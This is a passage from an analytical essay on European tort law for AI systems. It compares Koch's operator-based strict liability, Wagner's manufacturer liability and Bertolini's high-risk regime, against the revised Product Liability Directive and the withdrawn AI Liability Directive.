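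The experts also exclude smart home appliances from strict liability in most cases, but this leaves open who should prove what. Judging by the experts' criteria, ordinary fault liability seems sufficient for a watering system, with a presumption against anyone who withholds the log, because water damage is expensive but seldom threatens life. Key finding 27 might still reverse the burden of proof if proving fault turned out to be disproportionately costly.

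Presumed fault would suit a robotic lawnmower in a private garden beside a footpath, though no source classifies it that way. Its blades could maim a child, but it is light and slow and normally stays on its owner's land. The owner knows where he let it run and whether he checked the boundary, much as a dog's owner knows whether he shut the gate. The case for strict liability becomes much stronger if the town council runs a larger version in a public park.

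Koch and colleagues say only that the law should treat cases like the hiring tool separately. Leaving them to equality law and ordinary fault would be consistent with their reasoning. A rule about dangerous machines is a poor way to deal with discrimination, even though discrimination is no less serious a wrong.

### A general clause or a list

A legislator who accepts this division still has to write it into a statute, either as a list of machines or as a general clause that describes the required danger. With a list, owners and insurers know in advance which machines are subject to strict liability. But victims of a new kind of robot have to prove fault until parliament adds it to the list, unless the courts may extend the list by analogy. A general clause can cover the new robot immediately, but a court decides only after the accident whether the robot was dangerous enough. The Expert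 Group notes that some European countries have very few strict liabilities and often stretch the notion of fault instead.

The case for a general clause, like the one Koch and Koziol first drafted for the Principles, is stronger for AI because nobody knows which machines the next decade will bring. But the lawnmower shows how much such a clause would leave to judges, and examples in the text would help them. If the clause listed delivery robots and cargo drones as typical cases but not the only ones, it would give operators fair warning and still cover future machines.

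Austria, Koch's own country, has struggled to legislate on these questions. *Tort Law Reform in Austria* (2025) recounts how three competing drafts have failed since the turn of the millennium, and Koch sees at most "a slight silver lining". In May 2025 the Austrian Jurists' Conference, a forum for lawyers of all professions, discussed the subject in Innsbruck with an expert opinion by Koch, *Zukunftsfähiges österreichisches Haftungsrecht* ("Austrian liability law fit for the future").

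The programme of the Österreichischer Juristentag (2025), as the conference is called in German, attributes the long delay to a lack of courage. It presents two European initiatives as the occasion to try again: the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, and the Commission's proposal for a directive on AI liability, since withdrawn. Andreas Geroldinger of the University of Linz spoke on the overall concept of a reform, and Bernhard Burtscher of the University of Liechtenstein on insurance. Gottfried Musger, a presiding judge of the Supreme Court, covered the border between substantive law and procedure, which includes presumptions and disclosure duties.

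Koch is also involved in revising the Principles. He leads the European Group on Tort Law, according to his profile at OeAD, Austria's agency for education and internationalisation. If the Group adopts a broader rule on strict liability, Article 4:201 will no longer have to make up for Article 5:101 being so narrow. It could then cover moderate dangers such as the lawnmower, preferably with a few examples restored.

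## Rival views on who should pay and on what basis

Koch's division of AI uses by danger makes sense only if the operator is a suitable person to hold liable. Gerhard Wagner, professor of private law at the Humboldt University in Berlin, calls the operator the "wrong addressee of liability" in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) and would hold the manufacturer liable instead.

### Liability of the manufacturer

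Wagner judges liability rules by whether they prevent harm, so he sees no point in imposing strict liability on people who cannot avoid accidents by taking more care. The driver of an ordinary car determines its speed and direction, but in a driverless car he is only a passenger. Wagner argues that bus passengers should not have to pay for an accident that the bus caused. The manufacturer programmed the driverless car and usually keeps some control over it through updates. It must even stop the passenger from interfering, because allowing this would be far too dangerous.

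They could use the machine less, but Wagner replies that a manufacturer can charge more for heavier use, as motor insurers already do. He would keep users' existing liability for their own carelessness, and the existing liability of car keepers in countries such as Germany and France. He and Koch therefore reach the same result for self-driving cars there. They disagree about machines such as delivery robots, for which Koch would add strict liability where none exists. Wagner calls a revival of strict operator liability "the worst of all possible outcomes".

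Wagner also sees little point in a separate category for the backend operator, the company that keeps defining a system's features after sale. The European Parliament's 2020 draft used the term, but he considers its backend operator more or less identical to a manufacturer that keeps supplying data and services. The draft gave product liability priority over its own rules for backend operators, and lawyers disagreed about whether this excluded claims under those rules or only meant that product liability came first. If he is right about the overlap, the category creates a dispute about precedence without giving the victim anyone new to sue. The best defence of the category, which is missing from the ELI response, is that a backend operator would have to pay even if its software had no defect.

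Koch and his co-authors answer the main argument by noting that where the law makes a car's keeper strictly liable, a victim hurt by a defect can sue either the keeper or the manufacturer, but if there is no defect, only the claim against the keeper is left. Wagner concedes that product liability still depends on a defect. He thinks lawmakers should consider dropping that requirement in a future world dominated by AI, but in 2022 he did not think the technology justified it. Karner and Koch's survey found that in some countries no strict liability regime applied to drones, so it is not safe to assume, as Wagner does, that national strict liability already covers technical devices with a high risk of injury.

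The bus example also supports Koch more than it first appears to. In many countries, a bus company is liable as keeper if its bus injures someone, even if the cause was a hidden brake fault that the company could not have prevented. A retailer that sends out delivery robots is like the bus company, while a woman asleep in her own driverless car is more like the passengers. Koch and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the premise that whoever controls a risk and profits from it should bear its cost.

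Both sides reject making the machine itself liable. The Parliament raised the idea of legal personality for robots in 2017. Wagner objects that a machine without money could not pay victims, and that if it were given a fund, the money would still come from manufacturers and operators, and victims would bear any loss above the size of the fund. Koch and colleagues consider legal personality unnecessary for tort law.

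### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

Much of what Wagner wanted is now EU law. The revised directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and applies to software wherever it runs. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability"), says this includes AI systems, programs built into a device and cloud services. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates, as long as they control the software. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control may also be liable as a manufacturer.

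The directive also covers more kinds of loss, including psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Under the old rules, the owner bore the first 500 euros of property damage. The directive makes claims easier to prove as well. Courts can order a manufacturer to present its evidence in an understandable form, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

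The gaps matter more for Koch's argument. The directive still requires a defect, and it keeps the development-risk defence, which releases a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may depart from this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. Elsewhere, it could defeat a claim over driving software if nobody could have foreseen that the software would fail in one rare combination of light and traffic.

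The directive does not cover some kinds of loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for business. Wagner gave an example of the business exclusion when the directive was still a draft: if a self-driving car damages a private car and a delivery van, only the private car's owner can claim under the directive. Likewise, the grower whose greenhouse was smashed by a drone's falling load would have to rely on national law even if the drone's software was plainly defective.

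Merely using AI does not make a business a manufacturer, and its liability remains a matter for national law. The directive largely forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser product liability rules, but Article 2(4)(b) preserves national liability on grounds other than a defect, which leaves room for Koch's proposal. Denmark relies on this provision to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors. A rule that made the operator of a heavy delivery robot liable because of the danger the robot creates, whether or not it is defective, should fall under the same provision.

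Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many have been slow. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Januschewsky reports that consultation on the Austrian justice ministry's draft closed on 12 November, but that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so people harmed by older products will depend on the old rules for years.

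### Fault liability with easier proof

The Commission's second proposal of September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, left fault liability and the definition of compensable loss to national law and changed only the rules of evidence. Its supporters could say that this corrected the actual imbalance, that only the defendant has the records, without making careful people pay. It also addressed the worry about equal treatment, since its purpose, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history of the file, was to give people harmed by AI the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies.

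Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the maker of the hiring tool to disclose evidence about it if the job applicant marked down for a career break made a plausible case that the tool had harmed her. If the maker refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty to use suitable training data. If that breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the tool's output, the court would also have presumed that it did. The applicant would still have had to prove that she didn't get the job because of the low ranking, and to find a rule of national law that compensates such a loss.

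The conditions varied with the type of system and defendant. A claim against the maker of a high-risk system had to rest on a breach of one of a closed list of duties in the AI Act. The presumption applied against a business using such a system only if the business had committed a lapse such as ignoring the instructions or feeding in irrelevant data. For other AI, the court also had to find causation excessively difficult to prove. Wagner expected little benefit from the proposal because the revised product liability rules already offered similar help against manufacturers, and users had so few duties that they would rarely breach one. He saw some value in it for damaged business property, violations of personality rights such as privacy and reputation, and some purely financial losses.

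Koch and colleagues likewise support logging, disclosure and cautious presumptions, but the presumption they discuss goes further, because the defendant would have to prove that it took care even if it had withheld no evidence. Neither presumption helps a victim if the evidence shows that nobody was careless. Koch's premise gives a reason to make the operator of a dangerous machine pay anyway, but it gives no such reason for the hiring tool, where the Commission's proposal would have been most useful.

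The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In May 2025 the Parliament's committee for the internal market and consumer protection called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and in October the Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

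The dispute returned to the Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right Swede Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. That comparison is an argument for holding manufacturers liable, which the revised directive already does when faulty AI injures someone.

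Van Sparrentak also demands that a new act cover testing and development, where the gap in liability is harder to close. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) uses recent incidents with AI agents to raise the question of who is responsible when a system does harm before anyone has sold it. Product liability starts when a product reaches the market or enters service. Operator liability could start earlier, since a developer that tests a system is already operating it. Koch and colleagues do not discuss this case.

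### Strict liability for high-risk AI

Some lawyers think Koch's approach is too narrow. The European Parliament (2020) called for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation ...*, adds that operators of other systems would have faced a presumption of fault, and that the draft did not fully settle the position of manufacturers. Wagner describes the basic idea as extending a modified version of Germany's liability for motor vehicles to all high-risk AI. Victims across the EU could then have claimed against the person who runs the system without having to show a defect or a careless act.

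Koch and colleagues would not go as far as the Parliament's draft, although it had the same two kinds of operator as the Expert Group's report. They object in particular to the losses the draft would have covered. According to the legislative tracker Parltrack, these included significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Koch and colleagues "strongly advise" against such hybrid terms, which do not fit existing national concepts of damage.

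Andrea Bertolini, who teaches private law and directs a research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, revived the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Bertolini argues that product liability has failed victims, since few sued under the 1985 directive and even fewer won. AI makes this worse because so many companies contribute to one system that working out each one's role may be very expensive. Bertolini would therefore require the victim to be paid first by a single operator, who controls the system and benefits economically from it. That operator could insure the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the supply chain.

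The study compared four options for the AI Liability Directive, which was then pending. It favored strict liability for high-risk systems, ideally in a regulation that would apply directly in every member state, and accepted a clear fault-based rule for the same systems as second best. Bertolini opposed withdrawing the proposal because each country would then write its own rules, but thought adopting the Commission's text would be even worse, because it would cause the same fragmentation and make a better law harder to pass. Three months later, the Commission withdrew the proposal without replacing it.

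Holding a single operator liable improves on the Expert Group's test of who has more control, because the victim need not investigate how two companies divided their work. Koch could adopt this without changing his premises, and the Expert Group itself wanted legislators to name the liable operator in advance where possible. The argument from fragmentation is less convincing. Finland and Sweden propose easier conditions for the presumptions in the revised Product Liability Directive than the text seems to allow, so even a directive meant to produce uniform law leaves differences. Koch and colleagues would also rather accept some variety, as they do with vicarious liability.

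A more basic objection is that AI is the wrong category for strict liability because its uses differ so much in risk. Wagner sees no good reason to apply strict liability to AI "across the board", and argues that liability rules normally apply whatever the technology. Koch and colleagues agree. This is an objection to strict liability for every AI system, but not to a rule for cargo drones or heavy robots. Whether it weakens the Parliament's and Bertolini's positions depends on how well "high-risk" identifies the dangerous uses.

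### Control after a remote update

Wagner and Koch would stress different facts if a retailer's delivery robot received new software overnight, took a kerb too fast the next morning and hit a child. Wagner would stress the update, which the retailer did not write and perhaps could not refuse, while Koch would stress the retailer's choice to send the robot past a school at half past eight.

The law is fairly clear about the manufacturer. An update can make a product defective long after its sale, and the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Wagner reads the 2022 draft as applying the later date only to what the update changed, so that courts judge the untouched hardware by the standard at the time of sale. These rules don't settle whether the retailer should also pay. *Product Liability in the Age of AI* suggests a compromise that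 combines truly strict liability for particularly dangerous products with supplementary liability of commercial users.

Wagner is more persuasive about private owners, who mostly just switch the machine on, than about companies that plan routes and run fleets. But both he and the Expert Group argue from how these machines work. Accident records that separated software failures from poor choices about when and where to use the machines would be better evidence, and neither offers any.

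### Prevention or only a shift of cost

Economists argue that strict liability, unlike fault liability, discourages activities whose expected harm exceeds their profit even when they are done carefully. Suppose one extra robot delivery earns a retailer 2 euros and, even with every sensible precaution, carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs 30,000 euros. The expected harm is 3 euros. Under fault liability, the careful retailer would not have to pay for the injury, so it makes the delivery. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose 1 euro, so it does not make the delivery.

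Wagner answered that a liable manufacturer could add the 3 euros to the price of each trip. That works if the retailer pays by the trip. If it buys the robot outright, an extra delivery costs it nothing more, however much the manufacturer has added to the purchase price. Wagner's answer also fails if the injury in the example occurs without any defect, a point Koch and colleagues do not raise, because the manufacturer is then not liable either and has no reason to charge for it. Insurance weakens the effect of operator liability in a similar way unless the premium rises with the number of trips.

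Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made manufacturers invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation. This weakens Wagner's argument, which relies on incentives, and Koch and colleagues' expectation that a presumption of fault would encourage safer design. It matters less to the case for operator liability, which rests mainly on fairness. However, product liability rules were unlikely to change manufacturers' behaviour much when victims seldom used them, and the finding does not extend to operators. Researchers could compare how often drones cause harm in countries that impose strict liability for them and in countries that do not. Until someone does, the claim that strict liability would make AI operators more careful, or less active, is a plausible but untested prediction.

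### The AI Act's categories as a test for liability

Bertolini prefers to define liability by the AI Act's high-risk category because companies would then have one set of terms for safety and compensation, and would know in advance which systems were covered. These are advantages over a general clause, but Koch and colleagues reply that a high-risk system need not be inherently dangerous.

Hacker (2022) also favours strict liability for some high-risk AI, but in effect concedes that the high-risk category is too broad. He separates systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI, from systems that rank and reject people, such as credit scoring. Some applicants will lose out even when a scoring system works perfectly, so Hacker would apply only rebuttable presumptions to such systems. The distinction is sensible, but a legislator who adopts it needs a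 second test besides the Act's category. That test would also place medical AI under strict liability, whereas the Expert Group doubted that surgical robots needed it.

The category can also change for reasons unrelated to danger. Stanciuc reports that a recent package of amendments cut back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it. If liability depended on the Act, a change meant to spare companies paperwork could take away an injured person's claim. A legislator could avoid this by copying the list into a liability statute, but would then have to update it separately. Supporters of the category would need figures on injuries from AI systems inside and outside it to show that it matches danger well enough. None of the arguments considered here, whether Hacker's distinction, Bertolini's proposal or Koch's comparison of robots with cars, rests on such figures.
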